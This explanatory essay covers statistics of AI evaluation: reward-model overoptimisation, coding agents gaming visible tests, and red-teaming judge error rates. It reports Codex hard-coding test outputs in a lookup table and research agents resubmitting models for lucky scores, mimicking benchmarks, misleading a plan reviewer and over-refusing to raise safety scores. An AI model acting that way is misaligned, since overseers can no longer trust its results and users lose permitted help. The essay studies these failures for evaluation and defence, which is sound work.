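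This could happen if a model's values form early and then persist. A weak model may be unable to fake honesty, so honesty training at that stage might make it truly honest, even though a more capable model could learn to fool the same test. A badly chosen measure could instead favor dishonesty. If developers reward models for confessing few mistakes, a mostly honest model with some faults will do worse than a dishonest one that never admits any.

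The choice also depends on the budget. Discarding failures takes between five and six complete training runs on average in this example, and a developer whose runs cost billions of dollars may refuse to discard that many. If she will release the first model regardless of the test result, only the base rate matters, so it makes sense to train on any measure that raises it. A cheaper compromise is to use the test on small trial runs to find out which ideas tend to fail, and to keep a different test for the final model.

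Researchers therefore have to determine empirically how much training on a particular measure improves models and how much it degrades the measure. The formula doesn't supply those numbers, and nobody has measured them reliably for alignment. For simpler goals, researchers can measure both.

### Choosing the best of many answers

Gao and colleagues experimented with reward models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Developers then use its predictions as the score. In best-of-n selection, a language model writes $n$ answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the one it scores highest.

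Gao and colleagues used a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of human judges because having people judge every selected answer would have been expensive. They trained smaller reward models to imitate the large one and used them to select answers. They could then compare the score the search maximised with the "true" score from the large model.

As $n$ grew, the true score rose at first and then fell. They described this with the formula

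$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}},$$

where $R$ is the gain in true score over a single answer, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the reward model. The quantity $d$ measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the language model would normally write. The gain peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. If it peaks at 20 answers, for example, it will have disappeared by about 10,000.

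Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers. They then tested it on up to 60,000, and it predicted those results well.

Normally distributed noise can't explain the fall in true score, because it would only have made the gains smaller than expected. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to extremal Goodhart, in which selection favours answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. The coefficient $\beta$ in their formula mostly captures this effect and was smaller for larger reward models.

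Best-of-n selection doesn't change the language model. It only discards answers, as the developer in the alignment example discarded models, but it did harm when it had enough answers to choose from. The developer stopped at the first model to pass a fixed test, whereas best-of-n selection looks for the highest score. This is like raising the cut-off in the table of 10,000 programs. So discarding failures is safe only if the search is limited or high scores remain trustworthy.

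When Gao and colleagues trained the language model with reinforcement learning instead, its true score also rose and then fell. Reinforcement learning can make the problem worse than one-off selection does, because it makes high-scoring behaviour more common in later attempts. A common precaution is to penalise the model for moving too far from its starting point. In these experiments, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early and gave no better true score at a given distance from the starting point. Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on the training settings.

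Collecting new human comparisons during training and updating the reward model should help more. They calculate that this reduces the extremal part of the problem but leaves the regressional part unchanged, assuming that each new reward model is as good as the last. They did not test that assumption.

Some newer methods train a language model directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these methods also overoptimise, and that the formula Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning fits them well. Correcting for answer length didn't solve the problem and may have worsened it, which suggests that removing one known flaw can leave many others for a search to exploit.

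More preference data helps, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and selected from 8,192 answers per prompt. The highest true gain grew roughly as $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. If that trend continued, improving by as much again as from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would take about 1.2 billion comparisons, 4,000 times the largest number used.

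All these experiments probably understate the difficulty in one respect, because the large model that stood in for people copied human judgement imperfectly and its errors didn't count as failures. Gao and colleagues also didn't expect their models to be capable of adversarial Goodhart, another of Manheim and Garrabrant's mechanisms, in which someone deliberately games the measure. By 2026, coding agents were doing something very close to that.

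### Coding agents and hidden tests

When an AI agent writes more code than anyone can read, developers rely on automated tests to check whether it works. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) measured how far such tests can be trusted. They gave coding agents 30 tasks, from a small program for reading data files to an entire operating system, each with a written specification and two sets of tests. The agents could see and repeatedly run the visible tests, which checked each feature separately. The hidden tests checked whether the same features worked together, as the specification required. For a database, the visible tests might check sorting and filtering separately, while a hidden test would use both in one query.

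Every agent could pass nearly all of the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests varied widely. For Claude Code, the gap between visible and hidden scores was 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on the search method. Longer tasks had larger gaps. The 90th percentile of the gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, although length explained only a fifth of the variation.

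In the clearest exploit, Codex had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. It used an existing compiler to get the correct outputs for the visible tests, then stored them in a 2,900-line table. The resulting program recognised each test program and looked up its output instead of compiling it. Earlier in the same search, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines.

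| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Real compiler | 53% | 43% |
| Lookup table | 97% | 0% |

The search program kept the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests. The hidden tests exposed the table immediately, but no correction for multiple comparisons would have ruled it out. The tasks had 59 visible tests on average, and with that many, the difference between 97% and 53% is more than six standard errors. It would still be significant after a Bonferroni correction for a million comparisons.

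Zhao and colleagues define reward hacking too broadly, as any gap between the two scores. Their reasoning is that a program that fully met the specification would pass both sets of tests. But a program with unintentional bugs is also likely to fail more of the combined tests, since more can go wrong in each one, and even the real compiler had a gap of ten points. When Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs, they found that deliberate exploits were rare. Most failures came from features that worked separately but not together. One database passed all the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones.

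The distinction hardly matters to a developer who sees only the visible score, because both kinds of program look finished. Searching longer doesn't reliably fix either, since the gap persisted throughout the search and the most severe cases often got worse. Adding combined tests to the visible set reduced the gap for a database task from 35 points to 9 but increased it for the compiler by 25 points. More capable models had smaller gaps, which suggests that part of the problem is lack of skill and may shrink as agents improve.

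### Agents that search for training methods

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to search for training methods that would correct ten faults in small language models. The faults included deception, bias, and sycophancy, which means agreeing with users when they are wrong.

For each fault, five agents worked in parallel. Each agent proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and submitted it for scoring. It then saw the scores and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The agents typically tried around 150 to 200 methods per fault.

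Chen and colleagues had the agents try to improve a combined score on three to five "hill-climbing" benchmarks, giving them the benchmarks' names but not the questions. They held out a further benchmark for each fault and gave the agents neither its name nor its scores. The combined score was a geometric mean, so a method had to improve every hill-climbing benchmark to score above zero. The evaluator also rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general abilities.

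Chen and colleagues report that the best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the gap to a perfect score on the hill-climbing benchmarks. The winner's curse makes these figures somewhat too high. On the held-out benchmarks, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten faults. The methods also reduced almost all of the faults when tested with Petri, an automated audit in which another model invents new situations to provoke them. Petri played no part in choosing the methods.

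Using several benchmarks seems to have been important. Chen and colleagues gave one team a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the text it is processing. The winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two others that the team had not optimised for, it closed 2% of the gap on one and made the model worse by 12% on the other. Three larger teams each tried to improve a single benchmark of resistance to harmful requests, and their winning methods improved results on those benchmarks but, on average, hardly at all on unseen ones.

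These searches also produced models that scored well on safety by refusing more requests, including harmless ones. In another experiment, agents spent a week improving a 32-billion-parameter model on ten kinds of behaviour at once. Chen and colleagues had set a limit on unnecessary refusals beforehand. The highest-scoring version reached 48.0 on the combined measure but exceeded that limit, and the best version within it scored 21.6. They rejected 73 versions, 69 of which refused too often.

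A limit of this kind can itself become a target. The version that scored 21.6 only just met the limit on refusals, as did the winner of a similar search with a larger model. The check on general abilities may also have missed real damage. All ten of the main winning methods reduced the model's score for following instructions, five of them by about 10 to 12 points. All ten passed the check, which could detect only drops of roughly 11 to 13 points or more. But if the methods had no real effect and each score was equally likely to rise or fall, all ten would fall only about once in 1,000 times. The evidence is weaker than that because the results are not fully independent, since they come from five base models and the same 200 prompts, but it still suggests a real loss of ability.

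Near the top of the ranking, higher benchmark scores brought little extra benefit. For two faults, Chen and colleagues also audited lower-ranked methods. Petri rates a model from 1 to 10, and lower scores are safer. For deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a mid-ranked method 5.4 and the winner 5.7. For prompt injection, the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. The extra points on the benchmarks might reflect luck, adaptation to those benchmarks, or real improvements too small for the audit to detect. Because they tested only four methods for each fault, Chen and colleagues do not settle which explanation is right.

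### Cheating by luck and cheating by exploit

A monitor running on Claude Sonnet 5, another Anthropic model, searched the agents' logs for cheating, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the cases it flagged. They found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 proposed methods (2.4%), and Chen and colleagues excluded those 39. In 26 cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model hoping for a better score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten cases involved training data that imitated the format of a benchmark, and in eight the agent tried to mislead the reviewer that approved its plans. Some cases fell into more than one category.

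Resubmission is the ordinary statistical problem, which the evaluator can fix by giving each model one score, averaging all its scores, or testing the winner again. Imitating a benchmark is an attempt to exploit the measure, and if it succeeds, the higher score will remain however many times the evaluator repeats the test.

Only one of the flagged methods reached the top three because of its fault, and it was a lucky resubmission. Chen and colleagues found no cheating in the methods they reported. This is encouraging, but the monitor can only count the cheating it detects, and they say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. A method could also exploit a flaw in a benchmark without the agent intending it, and then there would be no suspicious reasoning for a monitor to find.

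### Which corrections carry over to training

A developer can correct for lucky scores in training just as she would in evaluation, but exploits require a change in the measure.

| Remedy | Effect on a lucky score | Effect on an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter threshold | Makes it rarer | Can select for it |
| Same test again | Usually exposes it | None |
| New questions, same scorer | Usually exposes it | Exposes memorised answers |
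| Held-out test of a different kind | Usually exposes it | Exposes it unless the test shares the flaw |

A held-out test is therefore the most useful correction to carry over from science, but it has to differ from the training measure in more than its questions. The hidden tests in SpecBench worked because a model could not pass them with a table of stored answers. If both measures rely on the same automated grader, a model that has learned to exploit the grader's flaws will pass both.

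Preregistration partly carries over to AI training. Before each training run, the agents in Chen and colleagues' experiment had to describe their method in writing, and they couldn't change the description after seeing the score. This prevents an agent from inventing a reason for its success afterwards, but it doesn't stop a method from exploiting a benchmark. Fixing the limit on refusals in advance did more, because the researchers couldn't relax it when a version with more than twice the winning score exceeded it.

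Developers can also stop searching sooner. In best-of-n selection, searching through more answers eventually led to worse choices, whereas in drug screening, testing more inert drugs doesn't change how effective the working ones are. Where high scores are unreliable, a developer may do better to accept a good score that other measures support than to keep searching for the highest one.

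## AI red-teaming: what a found failure, a claimed pattern and a clean result each prove

Red-teaming is a search for inputs or situations that make an AI system fail. Testers write the inputs themselves or have another AI model generate thousands of them. An automated judge, usually a language model or a simple text-matching program, often decides which responses count as failures. The results can support a claim that a failure can occur, that the model tends to fail in a certain kind of situation, or that the testers found no failure. The number of attempts affects each claim differently.

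### One confirmed failure

Suppose a tester tries 10,000 times to get a model to reveal private data and succeeds once. That one success shows the model can reveal private data, however many other attempts fail. She doesn't need to correct for the number of attempts, because she claims only that the model did it once, which she observed. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call this use of red-teaming an "existence proof" and exempt it from their criticism of red-teaming statistics.

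But 10,000 responses are too many to read, so the tester uses an automated judge. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, it will produce about 100 false flags and at most one correct one. The tester would have about 100 flags even if the model had never failed.

In general, let $\pi$ be the share of attempts that really succeed, $\eta$ the probability that the judge flags a real failure, and $\phi$ the probability that it flags a harmless response. The share of flags that are correct is

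$$\frac{\pi\eta}{\pi\eta+(1-\pi)\phi}.$$

The share of flagged responses that are real failures follows Ioannidis's formula for the share of true findings, with the judge's detection rate in place of power and its false-positive rate in place of α. *Agentic Security* (2026) uses the formula to explain a batch of apparent failures that were mostly refusals. The model had quoted the harmful phrase while declining to help, and the text-matching judge had flagged the phrase. The paper estimates that such judges flag about 90% of real failures and 30% of harmless responses. If 5% of attempts produce real failures, only 14% of the flags are correct.

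Language models can also be poor judges of these responses. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 responses that one automated judge had flagged as harmful. On a balanced subset, four other judges were on average only slightly better than chance at telling harmful responses from harmless ones. This was a hard test, because every response had already triggered one judge. The paper counts 5,205 of the flagged responses as harmless, which would be 78%, but gives the percentage as 22%.

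It also finds that methods which make many attempts benefit most from the judge's mistakes. Some make up to 10,000 attempts at a single request and keep the response that a judge rates most harmful. With a false-positive rate of 1% and independent errors, even 100 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one false flag.

The tester therefore has to confirm each flag with a method that doesn't share the judge's weaknesses. Running the same judge again won't help if it flags every refusal that mentions a bomb. A human reader is better, but if she wrongly confirms 1% of harmless responses, one of the 100 false flags will survive on average, leaving the tester with one real failure and one false one. The tester is still making multiple comparisons, but over about 100 flags instead of 10,000 attempts. A second reader whose errors are independent of the first's would nearly always catch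 a false flag that the first one missed.

*AdversaBench* (2026) uses a panel of three automated judges, with another to break ties, and warns that agreement between judges can be misleading. Two judges that each flag 95% of responses at random will agree 90.5% of the time. *When Scanners Lie* (2026) uses disagreement between two judges to find the kinds of attack on which their verdicts are unstable, then verifies those independently.

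Confirmation also requires a definition of failure. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harmfulness, while 23 gave none. In their experiment, a model responded to a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Two automated judges flagged it for violence and two others treated it as parody. A tester who decides what counts as harmful after reading such a response has a forking path, so she should write down her criterion before she reads any responses.

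### Patterns chosen by search

A developer can't learn from one confirmed failure how often the model fails or what to fix. A pattern would be more useful, such as that the model tends to reveal private data when the user claims to be a doctor. But a pattern that someone picks out of thousands of responses is a hypothesis chosen by search, so testing it requires a correction for multiple comparisons.

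Madras and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, measured how often such patterns are false. They had AI agents look for patterns in five tasks, such as finding when a model writes longer recipes in French than in English, or when it draws cats of one colour more often than others. The agents used five existing methods, none of which included a statistical test. One just asked the model to describe its own behaviour. The most adaptive, an "investigator agent", kept a log of the responses and used it to choose its next questions.

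These methods had false discovery rates between 40% and 100% when averaged over all the tasks. Results for single tasks varied more. In the recipe task, one method had a rate of 83% when the agent ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash and 8% when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, although both agents studied the same model.

Madras and colleagues then let each method search with half of its budget and used the other half to test the proposed patterns on new queries. They applied e-BH to the results with a target FDR of 10%. This brought the false discovery rates close to the target, but the methods found 36% fewer true patterns on average. Testing on new queries probably explains part of the improvement, and halving the search budget probably explains part of the loss.

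Another part of the loss arises because e-BH requires the maximum number of hypotheses in advance. The recipe task allowed 900 queries in batches of 30, so an agent could test up to 30 patterns. For the agent to declare five findings at a target of 10%, each would need an e-value of at least 60. If the agent had committed beforehand to testing only ten patterns, an e-value of 20 for each finding would have been enough.

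Once the search is over, an agent can't simply substitute the number of patterns it actually tested. Suppose a false pattern does well by chance and the agent spends its remaining budget on it instead of trying others. The same luck then raises the pattern's e-value and, because fewer patterns are tested, lowers the threshold it has to reach, which the proof for e-BH doesn't allow.

DISCO, the method that Madras and colleagues propose, limits how the results can influence the search:

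1. The agent proposes a new pattern or returns to an earlier one. It fixes the statistical test and the baseline for each pattern before generating any queries for it.
2. The program sends the model a batch of new queries, 20 to 50 in these experiments, and calculates a p-value from the responses.
3. It converts the p-value into an e-value and multiplies the pattern's running total by it.
4. It stops testing a pattern when the total reaches 50, when it falls below 0.99, or after three batches.
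5. When the budget runs out, the program applies e-BH to the totals, using the number of patterns the agent actually tested.

In the standard version, the agent chooses what to test next without seeing the responses or the exact totals. It sees only a rough category for each pattern, such as whether it is still active or has reached the upper limit. Given these categories, the exact e-value of a false pattern has no further effect on how many patterns the agent tests.

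The categories still carry some information, so DISCO adjusts the level at which it runs e-BH. Let $\bar K$ be the maximum number of patterns, $P_H$ the probability that a false pattern reaches the upper limit, and $E_A$ the highest average e-value, over the permitted numbers of batches, of a false pattern that has not reached it. The program estimates $P_H$ and $E_A$ by simulation. To keep the FDR at or below $\alpha$, it runs e-BH at

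$$\alpha^* = \frac{\alpha-\bar K P_H}{E_A}.$$

The experiments used a variant that calculates the adjustment after the run. Its guarantee can fail if a false pattern reaches the upper limit. The average probability of this was about 3%.

| Method | FDR, text tasks | FDR, image tasks | True patterns per run, text | True patterns per run, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model about itself | 93% | 67% | 1.0 | 3.6 |
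| Investigator agent | 27% | 53% | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Investigator agent with e-BH | 2% | 10% | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Batch testing with e-BH and a fixed maximum | 1% | 0% | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| DISCO | 0% | 1% | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| Batch testing, no correction for the number of patterns | 1% | 1% | 7.9 | 5.9 |

DISCO found more true patterns than the other methods that control the FDR, and its FDR stayed far below 10%. It did worse on a task about completing symmetrical drawings, finding only about one true pattern per run. The uncorrected investigator agent found about two on that task, but 41% of its findings were false.

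The method in the last row declares a pattern as soon as the pattern's e-value reaches 10, however many others the agent has tried. Surprisingly, it worked about as well as DISCO, probably because many of the patterns the agents proposed were real. In a simulation where real patterns were rare, it exceeded its FDR target and DISCO did not.

All these figures rely on a replication check, since nobody has a complete list of a model's real patterns. For each declared pattern, the agent generated 100 new queries and tested the pattern again. Madras and colleagues estimated the FDR from the p-values and counted a pattern as true if its p-value was at or below 0.05. This check can miss small effects. If the baseline is 20% and the true rate is 25%, a test on 100 queries has about a 28% chance of detecting the difference. The check can also confirm a false pattern, because the same agent writes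 the queries and creates the automated graders for both the search and the replication. If the agent words its French requests so that they invite longer answers, a pattern of longer answers in French will replicate even if it doesn't hold for French requests in general. Madras and colleagues acknowledge that a pattern may not hold beyond one way of generating prompts, and leave this for later work.

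The tasks were also mild. Recipe length and cat colours are easy to measure and vary often, but dangerous failures may be rare and hard to grade. With at most three batches of 50 queries per pattern, DISCO as used here would almost never detect a situation where a model fails once in 10,000 attempts.

### Comparing attack success rates

Red-teaming papers usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack succeeds. Readers compare these rates to decide which model is safer or which attack is stronger. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that such comparisons are often invalid because the rates measure different things.

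In one published comparison, a new method succeeded on 89% of requests and an older one on 31%, but the new method had 392 attempts per request and the older one had a single attempt. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is $1-0.99^{392}$, or 98%. The gap therefore can't show which method is better per attempt.

Chouldechova and colleagues also repeated each request 50 times without any attack. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best of 17 published attacks had a reported success rate of 88% on the same model with about as many attempts, and most of the others were below 60%. These figures are only roughly comparable because the judges were not identical, but a new attack should at least outperform repetition with the same number of attempts.

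The choice of requests matters too. In the same evaluation of 17 attacks, those on two OpenAI models succeeded most often in the political activities category, at a rate of over 80%. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests in that category and found that only one clearly asked for something OpenAI's policy prohibited, so compliance with the other nine was weak evidence of a safety failure.

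Even with the same requests and the same number of attempts, the judge's errors can distort the comparison. The measured attack success rate is $\pi\eta+(1-\pi)\phi$, where $\pi$ is the true rate, $\eta$ is the share of the model's failures that the judge catches, and $\phi$ is the share of harmless responses it wrongly flags. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each fail on half of the requests, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's responses correctly. But it catches 76% of the first model's failures and flags 16% of its harmless responses, compared with 90% and 30% for the second. The measured rates are therefore 46% and 60%, although the models are equally safe.

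Wan and colleagues applied eight automated judges to the same 1,040 responses from two Llama models, and the measured attack success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. One judge gave 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3, while another gave 3.5% and 7.7%. A human annotator found almost no difference (4.2% and 5.0%). The second judge had mostly flagged refusals to requests about bombs and weapons. Its result remained significant after a Holm correction, but that correction doesn't account for a biased judge. The human labels came from one person, so they are only a reference point.

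### What a clean result shows

If testers find no failures, the number of attempts becomes essential. Suppose each of $n$ independent attempts has a probability $p$ of producing a failure. The probability of finding none is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

$$n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{n},$$

because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small and $\ln 0.05$ is about −3. This is the rule of three. A model with a failure rate above $3/n$ would have less than a 5% chance of passing all $n$ attempts, so a clean result bounds the rate at about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. After 520 clean attempts, the size of one common set of harmful requests, the bound is about one failure in 174.

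That calculation assumes the judge catches every failure. If it catches only a share $\eta$ of them, the bound rises to $3/(\eta n)$. In the experiment by Wan and colleagues, one widely used classifier missed 21 of the 48 failures that the human annotator found. At that detection rate, the bound would be about $5.3/n$. The bound also assumes that nobody repeated the evaluation until it came out clean.

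Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result should change a developer's beliefs. Kaur works in the research group of a security vendor, but the calculation is elementary and easy to check. It compares a model that fails at some rate $p$ with one that fails half as often. A clean result multiplies the odds that the model has the higher rate by

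$$\left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^n.$$

With 520 attempts and $p$ = 1%, the odds fall by a factor of about 14. With $p$ = 0.1%, they fall by a factor of only 1.3, because even the worse model would usually pass. The table gives the number of clean attempts each standard requires.

| Standard | $p$ = 1% | $p$ = 0.1% | $p$ = 0.01% | $p$ = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of the higher rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
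| Worse model passes less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cut the odds by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The right standard depends on how bad each mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and both rates seemed equally likely beforehand, the developer needs to meet the standard in the last row. The eight test sets that Kaur examined contain between 250 and 2,100 questions, which is enough for fairly common failures but far too few for rare ones.

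Kaur uses 100,000 attempts as an example of a practical limit. Finding no failures in that many attempts can halve the odds of the higher failure rate only if that rate is at least 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, or about one failure in 72,000 attempts. The exact minimum depends on the comparison, and would be about half as high against a model that never fails.

A single failure proves that a model can fail, but in a large test it can also be evidence that the failure rate is low. A model that fails 1% of the time should produce about five failures in 520 attempts. If testers find only one, the odds of a 1% rate against a 0.5% rate fall by a factor of about seven.

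### How well the attempts discriminate

Skilled testers can learn much more per attempt than they could from a fixed list of questions. Kaur gives the example of a red-teaming campaign that finds a failure in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it finds nothing, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine, because that result has a 10% chance with an unsafe model and a 90% chance with an acceptable one. A fixed test would need about 4,400 clean attempts to do the same for a failure rate of 0.1%.

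A high success rate against unsafe models doesn't by itself make a clean result strong evidence. If another campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, even five independent campaigns that all find nothing provide slightly less evidence than one campaign of the kind above. These percentages are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for real campaigns. Each campaign counts as one trial, even if the tester makes 100 attempts, each building on the last.

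Testers can measure how often a campaign detects a failure by running it on a reference model known to have that failure. Kaur writes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them. Testers also need to know how often the campaign succeeds against acceptable models, which is harder to establish. If the model under test recognises the evaluation and behaves better than usual, the campaign may detect failures less often than the reference test suggests.

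A clean result also covers only the kinds of attempts the testers made. If users behave differently, the bound of $3/n$ may not apply to them. Kaur found that the requests in two popular safety benchmarks differ markedly from those in a sample of ordinary conversations. This finding doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks, because there is no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

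### Bonferroni as a reliability budget

For the most serious failures, a developer may care about the chance that even one occurs across all uses of a model. If each of $N$ uses causes the failure with probability at most $p$, the probability of at least one failure is at most $Np$, by the same argument that justifies the Bonferroni correction.

Suppose people will use the model a billion times and the developer tolerates a 1% chance of even one such failure. The failure rate can then be at most $10^{-11}$ per use (0.01 divided by $10^9$). By the rule of three, demonstrating this with 95% confidence would take about $3\times10^{11}$ clean trials, which is 300 times the number of uses. This ratio is 3 divided by the tolerated 1%, so it stays the same for any number of uses. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, testers would also have three billion false flags to check.

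Testing alone therefore can't support such a claim. Kaur suggests that some of the missing evidence could come from interpretability research, which examines how a model works internally, from structured expert judgement, and from trials of how much a model helps people do something dangerous. But Kaur doesn't calculate how much any of these could contribute, and each would need its own analysis of how often it gives the wrong answer.

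Testers can also count milder events that are more common than the failure. Kaur points out that a stricter judge, which counts borderline responses, raises the measured rate and can make it high enough to measure with a feasible test. To estimate the rate of the serious failure from this, the developer needs evidence of how often the milder event leads to it.

Another approach is to change the system so that the model doesn't have to be so reliable. A model without access to a bank account can't empty it, whatever the prompt. If only one use in 1,000 gives the model access to anything it could use to cause the failure, there are a million risky uses, and the limit on the failure rate in those uses rises to $10^{-8}$. If a separate monitor also stops 999 of every 1,000 failures, the limit for the model rises to $10^{-5}$, which would take about 300,000 clean trials to demonstrate.

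The developer then has to establish both figures. People can inspect the engineering behind the access limit and, in simple cases, prove it correct. By the rule of three, showing that the monitor misses at most one failure in 1,000 would require testing it on about 3,000 failures and having it catch them all. Since real failures are rare, the developer would have to produce them deliberately, for instance with models trained to fail, and these failures may be easier to catch than those that occur in use.
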